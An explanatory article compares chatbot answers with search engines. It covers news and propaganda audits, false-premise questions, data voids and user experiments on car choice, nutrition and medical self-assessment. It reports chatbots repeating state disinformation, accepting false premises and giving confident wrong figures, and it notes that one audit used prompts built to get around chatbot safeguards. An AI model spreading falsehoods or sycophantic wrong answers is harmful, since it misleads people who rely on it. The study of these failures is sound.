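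On the first Indian question, 16 of ChatGPT's 22 wrong answers said that India had never elected such a representative, and the other six contained invented names. On village councils, ten answers gave invented names or the names of activists who had never stood for election. On Irish county councils, ChatGPT gave no names and referred people to official websites and advocacy groups. The paper counts these non-answers as failures, as it does invented names, so ChatGPT's score of zero on that question does not mean that every answer contained a false statement.

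The answer key is lenient on some questions. The Irish questions asked "how many", which requires one complete list, but the paper gives credit to answers that name different sets of politicians.

UCD's announcement, *ChatGPT's LGBTQIA+-related answers up to 84% less accurate than Google searches* (2025), takes its headline number from the two largest gaps in the table. ChatGPT scored 12 percent against Google's 96 on one question and 0 percent against 84 on the other, so both gaps are 84 percentage *points*. In relative terms, ChatGPT was 87.5 percent less accurate on the first question and 100 percent less accurate on the second.

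ChatGPT users also checked their answers less. The team interviewed 23 participants, and by the paper's tally, 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users verified their answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. This suggests *overreliance*, or accepting a system's wrong answer without checking it. The sample is tiny, though, and comparing several websites is part of an ordinary search. One Google user complained of getting "a bunch of choices" instead of an answer.

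GPT-3.5 was already outdated when the paper appeared, so its accuracy figures are now historical. Marco Bastos, who led the study, expects the problem to persist after GPT-3.5 because people check a tool less the more accurate it seems. He may be right, but a study of one model can't test that prediction.

### News answers marked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test of chatbots' news answers, which did not include search engines. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial slant and the separation of fact from opinion, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The table gives the percentage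 of answers with at least one "significant" problem.

| Chatbot | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

The overall figure that people quote, 45 percent, includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones. Only 20 percent of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, which the journalists' instructions defined as errors that could materially mislead the reader. The four chatbots had similar rates of these errors, from 18 to 22 percent. Gemini's poor overall score came from missing, irrelevant or unverifiable sources.

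Many of the factual errors were outdated answers. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5 percent, counting extra questions that some broadcasters added.

The broadcasters made their test easier than the Tow Center's in one respect, by lifting their technical blocks on AI crawlers while they collected the answers. They started with questions that people had typed into search engines and kept those on which the most participating broadcasters had published. This ensured that relevant pages existed, which would also have helped a search engine.

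Like Oumi's test, this one can't show whether people would have done better with a list of links. When the chatbots were asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent of their answers had significant problems other than sourcing. A search would also have turned up articles from different days with different death tolls, and some readers would have chosen an old figure. The journalists didn't rate any human-written answers either, so there is no baseline for the 81 percent of chatbot answers in which they found at least a minor problem.

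The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own figures suggest some improvement. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, more than chance would explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be due to chance given the sample sizes of 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The second round may also have been easier, because the organisers had to set the questions further in advance and so included fewer breaking stories.

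In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45 percent figure. The figure was based on answers that were over a year old by then and came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A newer test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok also found a gap between the share of answers that failed on any measure and the share that contained a factual error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked the four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Of the answers about elections, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error.

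## Questions built on state propaganda

In June 2026 Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, turned the accusation into a test question: "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

Their experiment, which NPR reported in August 2026, included search engines, unlike the broadcasters' test. The chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 7 percent of their answers, while search engines failed to do so on 15 percent of their results pages. However, NPR judged the two by different rules, and the size of the gap depends on those rules.

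### Thirty questions about 15 stories

The questions covered 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that treated the story as true. Six chatbots with web access and four search engines received all 30 questions. The counts below come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary on a trade site.

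| System | Outputs | Failed to challenge the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (7%) |
| Traditional search | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries | 62 summaries | A larger share than for search pages |

Every chatbot pointed out the false premise in the question about the monastery, and Gemini added that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign. Overall, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

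The AI summaries also debunked most of the narratives, but results varied widely between search engines. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo fell between the two.

### One good link and one late caution

A search page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. NPR graded the opening, body and conclusion of a chatbot's answer, so an accurate sentence in one part didn't make up for false ones elsewhere.

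Suppose a search for the monastery story returns ten links. The eighth is a fact-check, and the other nine blame Ukraine. The page passes under NPR's rule, which assumes that the reader finds the fact-check and believes it over the other nine links. But the Santiago team's lazy user would accept the first link and blame Ukraine, and the diligent user would do the same after three links.

In an answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI attributed a false claim to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't caution that it couldn't confirm the numbers until the sixth paragraph. The opening counts against the answer whatever comes later. If NPR had treated each paragraph like a link on a search page, the caution might have been enough for the answer to pass.

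Both rules therefore favour the search engines, which makes the chatbots' lower failure rate more impressive. But the chatbots' 7 percent does not count a large group of answers that were neither debunks nor failures. If three-quarters of the 180 answers (about 135) were debunks and 12 were failures, about 33 were neither. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' rate to 25 percent, well above the search engines' 15 percent.

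That comparison would also be unfair, because search pages have a middle group too. It includes the page with nine false links, which NPR's rule counts as a pass. The 12 failures and the 18 failures are probably the closest match available, since both seem to be outputs that didn't challenge the propaganda at all.

Google's spokesperson, Davis Thompson, objected that many of the responses marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare". DuckDuckGo made similar objections. The point about links has some force for AI summaries, because a link to a fact-check would be enough for a results page to pass, while a false summary got no credit for the same link. However, the link only helps readers who distrust the summary.

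The rarity of the queries matters less here. Few people ever ask who bombed a monastery in Kyiv, but those who do have often just seen the false version. Rarity also doesn't affect the comparison, because every system got the same questions. It does mean that 7 or 15 percent can't be treated as the share of all searches that mislead people.

### How much 15 stories can establish

A gap as wide as 7 against 15 percent would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if all 300 chatbot answers and search pages were independent. They aren't, because each story produced 12 chatbot answers and eight search pages. If all four search engines failed on one story in both wordings, that story would account for eight of their 18 failures.

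Two such stories would account for 16 of the search engines' 18 failures. Without them, the search engines would have failed on two of 104 pages, or 2 percent, and the ranking might reverse. One story could also have produced all 12 chatbot failures. The totals don't show how many stories the failures came from, so the test supports only the conclusion that chatbots with web access were not clearly worse than search pages on this material, and may well have been better.

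Comparisons between individual products are even weaker. The average chatbot failed on two of its 30 questions, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 to 21 percent. Even a chatbot with no failures in 30 questions could have a true failure rate of 10 percent.

### Questions that assume a falsehood

Half of the questions in NPR's test presupposed that the story was true. Tests devoted to such questions have found much higher failure rates. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the study of same-day news in which chatbots scored high on multiple-choice questions, also altered one detail in some of its questions. One asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, and its answer options included the news report's description of the nine victims.

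Four models that had scored 88–96 percent on the ordinary questions scored 19–70 percent on the altered ones. The study also recorded how often each model noticed the error.

| Model | Noticed the false premise (%) | Chose the right option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

The two columns differ because a model could notice the false premise while reasoning and still pick the tempting option, or pick the right option without noticing it. In conversation, the best reply would often be to correct the premise and then state the true fact, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. The scores therefore probably overstate how often a user would be misled. GPT-5, for example, got 81 percent of the altered questions wrong but accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time.

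These results look far worse than NPR's partly because the falsehoods differ in kind. A chatbot can find published denials of a propaganda story that has circulated for weeks, but nobody has published a denial of a detail that researchers altered for a test.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reports that models that reason at length before replying were 2–11 percent more accurate than other models on questions about health, science and general knowledge. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42 percent of false assumptions. Replies also varied with how strongly the user expressed the assumption.

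Neither study tested search engines. A search engine can't correct a false assumption in a query, but the assumption can change which pages the engine returns. Researchers have measured this effect with real searches.

### Searching for false news

NPR's rule for search pages does not cover what people believe after reading them. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on this in the United States. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, and the researchers asked some or all of them to search online first. The ground truth for each article was the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers.

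The table shows how much searching changed the share of judgments that an article was true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same articles as in 2, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
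| 4 | Articles on COVID-19, before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. In experiment 2, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had believed one changed theirs to "false".

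People who searched became more likely to believe articles, whether true or false. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones. Search seems better at confirming claims than at refuting them, which fits the Chinese study, where search engines did far better on questions whose answer was "yes".

For the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. At least one news site that NewsGuard rated unreliable appeared for 38 percent of people checking false articles and 15 percent of those checking true ones. Belief in false articles was higher among people who got at least 10 percent of their links from unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The participants chose their own search terms, so this doesn't prove that the unreliable links changed their minds.

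If the unreliable links did increase false belief, NPR's rule is very lenient toward search engines. A page needed only one unreliable link in ten to fall in the group associated with more false belief, but NPR's rule would pass a page with nine unreliable links.

Search terms greatly affected how often unreliable sites appeared. Some participants pasted in the headline or web address of the false article, and 77 percent of those searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches for that phrase, which reliable publishers had no reason to use, 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

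A slanted query doesn't always give worse results. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit of search results about supposed fraud in the 2020 US election, found that broad queries routinely returned more pages supporting the conspiracy theory than ideological queries did. The fraud story stayed in the news for months after the election, whereas the "engineered famine" article was only a few days old.

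Other evidence suggests that searching can help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of false videos before and after searching the web, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants already found the videos hard to believe, which may have led them to look for refutations. Aslett and colleagues had larger samples and, in two experiments, a control group that wasn't asked to search. But their participants searched before AI Overviews existed, and no group used a chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether asking a chatbot would have misled fewer people.

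### Subjects with few reliable pages

A *data void* is a subject on which the web has little reliable information. Traditional search can rank only the pages in its index, so if ten sites repeat a story and nobody has refuted it, the results can't include a refutation. A chatbot with web access usually draws on the same web. It may identify a site as unreliable or the story as implausible, but it has no better source to cite.

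False stories often start in a data void, where little reliable information is available online, because their inventors choose the names and details. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. The Danish military said it had no such instructor, and before the hoax the name referred online to an obscure 19th-century emigrant. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots nevertheless repeated the story as fact. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered extensively, all but DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

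Search results on broad propaganda themes are less one-sided. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) examined 2,183 pages that Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo returned in January 2024 for queries on 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe. Trained coders judged that 18 percent of the pages supported the narrative. The share was 8 percent for Hindi, 20 percent for English and 36 percent for Russian. Many of the supporting pages were on mainstream sites, so a list of known propaganda outlets missed most of them.

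If each link had an independent 20 percent chance of being false, a results page with five relevant links would have only false ones about once in 3,000 searches. NPR found this on 15 percent of pages. The two studies used different stories, but the difference suggests that false pages are heavily concentrated on particular subjects, so some searches return no accurate page.

Researchers disagree about whether propagandists are deliberately targeting chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from the following month, put 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries, and found that only 5 percent of the 416 answers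 supported the disinformation.

The later audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. It attributes the problem mostly to data voids. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were replies to narrow questions about details absent from mainstream coverage, and only four used the links to support a false claim. But data voids and deliberate flooding are compatible explanations, since filling the web with articles about an invented pilot is one way to exploit a void.

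A single fact-check may make chatbots much more likely to reject a false story. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from state influence operations. The models rejected 93 percent of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76 percent of the others. They repeated the disinformation in only 3 percent of answers, but another 16 percent would have left a reader unsure whether the story was true. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also get more ordinary news coverage, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference.

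Language matters for the same reason. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, put ten pro-China falsehoods to 11 chatbots in both languages. These are the percentages of answers that repeated the falsehood when the user was merely curious or already believed it:

| Subject of the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15 | 25 |
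| Taiwan | 33 | 38 |

When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot answered that there was no credible evidence of it. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Lin and Blachez think the results for Taiwan are worse because few international outlets report its local news. However, the figures for single chatbots come from small samples. Meta AI's rise from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin amounts to three more wrong answers out of 20.

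### Chatbot audits without a search arm

The best-known figure for chatbots and false news comes from an earlier audit, in which NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year before. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. All figures in this table are percentages, and the last row is calculated from the others.

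| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |
| False, of answers given | 26 | 35 |

The share of false answers nearly doubled, and the share of accurate ones also rose. Much of the increase in false answers came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have refused. Among the questions they answered, their error rate was about a third higher than before.

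NewsGuard used neutral prompts, leading prompts that assumed the claim was true, and malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. The 35 percent is therefore not an error rate for people asking honest questions. Results also varied by product. Euronews (2025) lists 10 percent for Claude, 17 for Gemini, 40 for ChatGPT and 57 for Inflection's Pi.

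NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average at just over 28 percent in January 2026. That may reflect some improvement, but the claims change between audits because they come from current news, and the newer audit included an eleventh chatbot. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

None of these audits put the questions to a search engine. The malicious prompts could not have had a search baseline, because traditional search can't write a false news story on request. The neutral and leading prompts would have worked as search queries, and NPR's experiment did essentially that.

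The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also tested chatbots without comparing them with a search engine. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing each fact-check. In August it reported 39 "major AI errors" from the first five months. Many involved pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated photo of a broken Ryanair cabin window that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all misidentified as real.

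The 39 entries in Full Fact's list can't be turned into an error rate, because Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked. They also don't give the number of wrong answers, because one entry can cover mistakes by as many as four models. Of the 39, 33 are from before the fact-checks appeared and six are from afterwards.

OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both points are reasonable, and a model that can't open a link has little information to work with. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

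Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online. Full Fact had seen Grok and Gemini correct their answers by citing its articles. A correct answer in the retest therefore doesn't show what answer Gemini's website would have given on the first day, before any fact-check was available.

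## Shoppers who used a chatbot or a search engine

Microsoft Research measured what people decided after using a chatbot or a search engine, rather than grading the tools' answers as NPR did. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to pick the better of two cars using either a language model or a search engine. The model's users took half as long and chose about as well, except on one car that the model tended to get wrong. On that one, 47 percent of them chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of the search engine's users.

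### Five pairs of cars

Each participant played the owner of a city delivery service choosing between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, because it could carry many parcels and still park easily. Cargo space meant all the space behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down, so each pair had one correct answer.

The team recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them $4 each regardless of how well they chose. It randomly assigned each person one tool to use for all five pairs. The search engine, built on Bing, returned links with short descriptions. The other tool used GPT-3.5 and answered in plain sentences from its training alone, without links, and couldn't refer back to earlier questions.

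The team drew the first four pairs at random from eight popular models. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The team had found that GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, which made it look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier.

| | GPT-3.5 tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pair | 1.6 | 3.4 |
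| Searches per pair | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct on the four routine pairs | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct on the 4Runner pair | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The difference of three percentage points on the routine pairs is not statistically significant. People also rated the two tools about equally reliable, although they did so just after the 4Runner question, when about half of the model's users had received a false figure.

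The search engine users did better than their queries would suggest. Many typed only the name of a car but found pages that already compared the two models.

### One question and no follow-up

The team traced what each of the model's 51 users had asked about the 4Runner pair.

| Questions asked | People | Chose correctly | Chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
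| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

All 30 people who asked one question made the choice that matched the model's reply. Most of the 23 who chose wrongly had pasted in the question from the instructions, while most of the seven who chose correctly had put it in their own words. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about that car again, even though the figure was oddly small for a large SUV.

GPT-3.5 didn't make the error in its replies to the 11 people who asked four or more questions. Four questions are enough to ask for the length and cargo space of each car separately, and the model may have handled those simpler questions better.

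The tool always gave the same reply to the same wording. Many of the 23 wrong choices may therefore come from a single reply that many people saw, and slightly different instructions could have changed the 47 percent figure substantially.

### A break-even at 6 percent

Whether the model's users do better or worse overall depends on how often they meet a question like the one about the 4Runner. If *h* is the share of such questions, the two groups' accuracies in percent are:

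model = 95.3 × (1 − h) + 47 × h

search = 92.3 × (1 − h) + 93 × h

The two groups' error rates are equal when 3 × (1 − h) = 46 × h, so h = 3 ÷ 49, or about 6 percent. If more than one question in 16 is hard, the model's users make more wrong decisions than the search users. In the experiment, one question in five was hard, which gives overall accuracies of about 86 percent with the model and 92 percent with search. Those totals mostly reflect how many hard questions the researchers chose to include.

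The 6 percent break-even is only an illustration. It depends on the three-point advantage on routine pairs, which could easily be due to chance. If the true advantage is zero, the model's users do worse as soon as there are any hard questions. If it is ten points, the break-even rises to 18 percent. The 46-point disadvantage on hard questions comes from one question about one car, and nobody knows what share of real shopping questions are like it.

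The search group was also smaller than the recruitment figure suggests. The published statistics correspond to 27 correct choices by 29 people. Together with the model's 51 users, that makes 80 people, ten fewer than the 90 the team recruited. If each person had an equal chance of being assigned to either group, a split at least as uneven as 51 to 29 would occur only about one time in 50, so the missing ten may mostly have been search users who gave up on the slower tool. Even if all ten had been search users and had chosen wrongly, the search group would have scored 69 percent, still well above the 47 percent scored by the model's users.

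### Disagreement and publishers' names

Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a results list shows disagreement between sources, as with the totals for Saturn's moons, and the publishers' names, both of which a single answer can hide. If one page gave the 4Runner's cargo space as 47 cubic feet and another gave 90, a reader who compared them would probably discover that the larger figure is for the space with the rear seats folded. The publishers' names would also let her trust the manufacturer over a site she had never heard of, whereas GPT-3.5's fluent answer showed neither conflicting figures nor publishers' names.

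This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the search results contained nothing comparable to the error planted in the model's answers. People using the search engine may have chosen correctly because the pages they opened were correct, which gave them little opportunity to rely too much on a wrong answer. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false news, so a list of links doesn't guarantee that people will notice an error. A fairer test would also plant a wrong page at the top of the search results.

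*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), a later version of the same study, reports that participants who gave the model a low reliability rating complained that it cited no sources. The researchers couldn't have supplied any, because in spring 2023 no company offered outside developers a model that searched the web.

### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, the team tried to prompt people to doubt wrong figures. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it might write next. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. One version also highlighted the other measurements in green.

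The team recruited 120 people, who each compared three pairs of cars. The last pair again included the 4Runner.

| Version of the tool | Correct on the last pair |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The colour highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a useful follow-up on the second pair, where the model was right, and 2 of 19 did so on the third, where it was wrong. With highlighting, the number rose from 5 of 24 on the second pair to 15 of 31 on the third. People with highlighting spent more time on the last pair but did not rate the tool significantly differently.

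The results can't be compared directly with the first experiment, because the team had to switch to an older model, GPT-3, to obtain the probabilities. They had also given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake, which would make the user more confident in it.

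Highlighting also fails when a model gives a high probability to a wrong answer. The 2025 paper notes that these probabilities don't necessarily match how often a model is right, and that training on people's preferences can make the mismatch worse. A false figure with a probability of 90 percent would have appeared in green. Even in this favourable test, more than 40 percent of people who saw coloured numbers chose the wrong car.

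Another possible remedy is to remind people to check. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 146 people research a debatable question, such as whether to ban social media for under-16s, with a chatbot that linked to its sources. Half of the groups also saw on-screen prompts, some of which suggested opening the links. People opened an average of 21 to 23 percent of the links without prompts and 24 to 27 percent with them. The prompts raised people's confidence in their judgments, but the published results don't cover whether those judgments were better informed.

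### Eight days of learning about nutrition

People use chatbots to choose a car in minutes, but also to learn a subject over days. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days, half with ChatGPT and half with Google. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day on the task and kept a diary. The Google group added "-ai" to each query to remove the AI Overview, so the study compared ChatGPT with traditional search.

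On the final knowledge test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. The paper's abstract says that ChatGPT users had worse learning outcomes on average, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The reported p-value, 0.069, fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences where ChatGPT users did worse. If differences in both directions are counted, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

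Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group completed the study. The others dropped out, or the team removed them for poor diary entries. Those who finished may differ from those who didn't, and in different ways in the two groups.

Two multiple-choice questions showed larger gaps. In the ChatGPT group, 57 percent correctly answered the question about reading a nutrition label, compared with 95 percent in the Google group. For the question comparing animal and plant protein, the figures were 21 and 57 percent. But the team tested all nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither gap would be statistically significant under the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for nine tests at once.

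These gaps can arise even when everything a chatbot writes is accurate, because it can leave out what the person needed to learn. One ChatGPT user wished for a real nutrition label to practise on, and another noted that ChatGPT assumed everyone eats meat.

The groups differed more clearly in how often their diaries mentioned checking. The Google group described comparing information with another source in 27 of 140 entries, and the ChatGPT group in 3 of 98. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 43 entries, while ChatGPT users never did. As in the Dublin study, some of this checking may have come from habit more than suspicion, but it still gave Google users more chances to come across a contradiction.

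### Newer experiments with planted errors

In 2026 two teams tested whether people notice errors made by stronger models. Like the Microsoft team, both arranged for the errors to occur.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared beside an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot with web search, and the team made sure half of these answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a page of Google results, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

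Checking depended on the person. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots checked less. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style, with emojis and "Amazing question!" at the start.

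Visiting more web pages didn't make people more accurate. The questions probably explain much of this, because the team had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. When asked which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant diversity, the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela instead of Colombia. Someone who checked Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries would have found support for the error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether checking helps when most web pages are right.

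People who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers, but it isn't clear that a second chatbot was the reason. They chose to consult those tools themselves and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), Møller, Bassignana and colleagues had 917 people answer questions about short YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant gave helpful answers in the first two rounds and plausible but false ones in the third.

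People who relied on that assistant without watching the relevant part of the video were right only about 20 percent of the time. Those who had watched it were 5 to 9 points less accurate than the group without an assistant. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may simply have been more careful. But the pattern makes sense, since someone who has seen the answer in the video can recognise a false one.

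When the same assistant's answers were honest, people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a one- to five-minute video were right about 85 percent of the time with its help, compared with about 50 percent without any assistant. If they had refused to rely on it, they would also have missed many correct answers.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time, and the more errors they saw, the less they used it. People can often see at a glance that a diagram is faulty, but a false cargo figure looks just like a true one. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), wrong AI Overviews likewise lowered the share of health questions that people answered correctly.

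### What carries over from GPT-3.5

The 47 percent figure doesn't show how a car buyer would do with a chatbot in late 2026, because GPT-3.5 had no web access and is several generations old. A current chatbot would probably look up the 4Runner and link to the page. Hard questions also quickly become easy for newer models. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions from a 2025 collection that web-searching models had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

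The finding that people tend to accept wrong answers has held up better. It applied to users of GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although the last two groups had an easy way to check. These experiments measure what people do when an answer is wrong. They can't show how often a chatbot is wrong in normal use, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. If errors become rarer, fewer people will be misled, but Marco Bastos of the Dublin study expects that people will then check less, which may make each remaining error harder to catch.

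Adding links to AI answers helps only the people who open them, and may reassure those who don't. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Aral in which links increased people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

Other shopping experiments give mixed evidence on whether chatbot users are faster and more satisfied, as GPT-3.5's users were. In *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), people chose the best of several products with ChatGPT or Google. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose just as well. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for a live event to attend, using a chat assistant, ordinary search filters or both. Those with only the chat assistant took longer and were less satisfied. They valued the event they chose at $24.97 on average, compared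 with $27.93 for those with only filters and $30.44 for those with both.

In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students took about 19 minutes to solve academic problems with a GPT model, 24 with Google and 30 with both. Those who used both were the most accurate.

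## Medical self-assessment by members of the public

Researchers in the Santiago study put the 150 health questions directly to the models, without human users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), based at the University of Oxford, tested models both with and without users. They gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom had one of the same models to help them. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than a control group without a chatbot.

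### Ten patients and two questions

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Others described gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

Participants chose which healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and only the doctors' choice counted as correct. They also named all the conditions they considered relevant. This second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had drawn up without knowing the intended answers.

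The team randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Cohere's Command R+ searches the web before it answers. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to each model 600 times.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
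|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People using one of the three | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |
| Control group | 48 at most | 42–44 |

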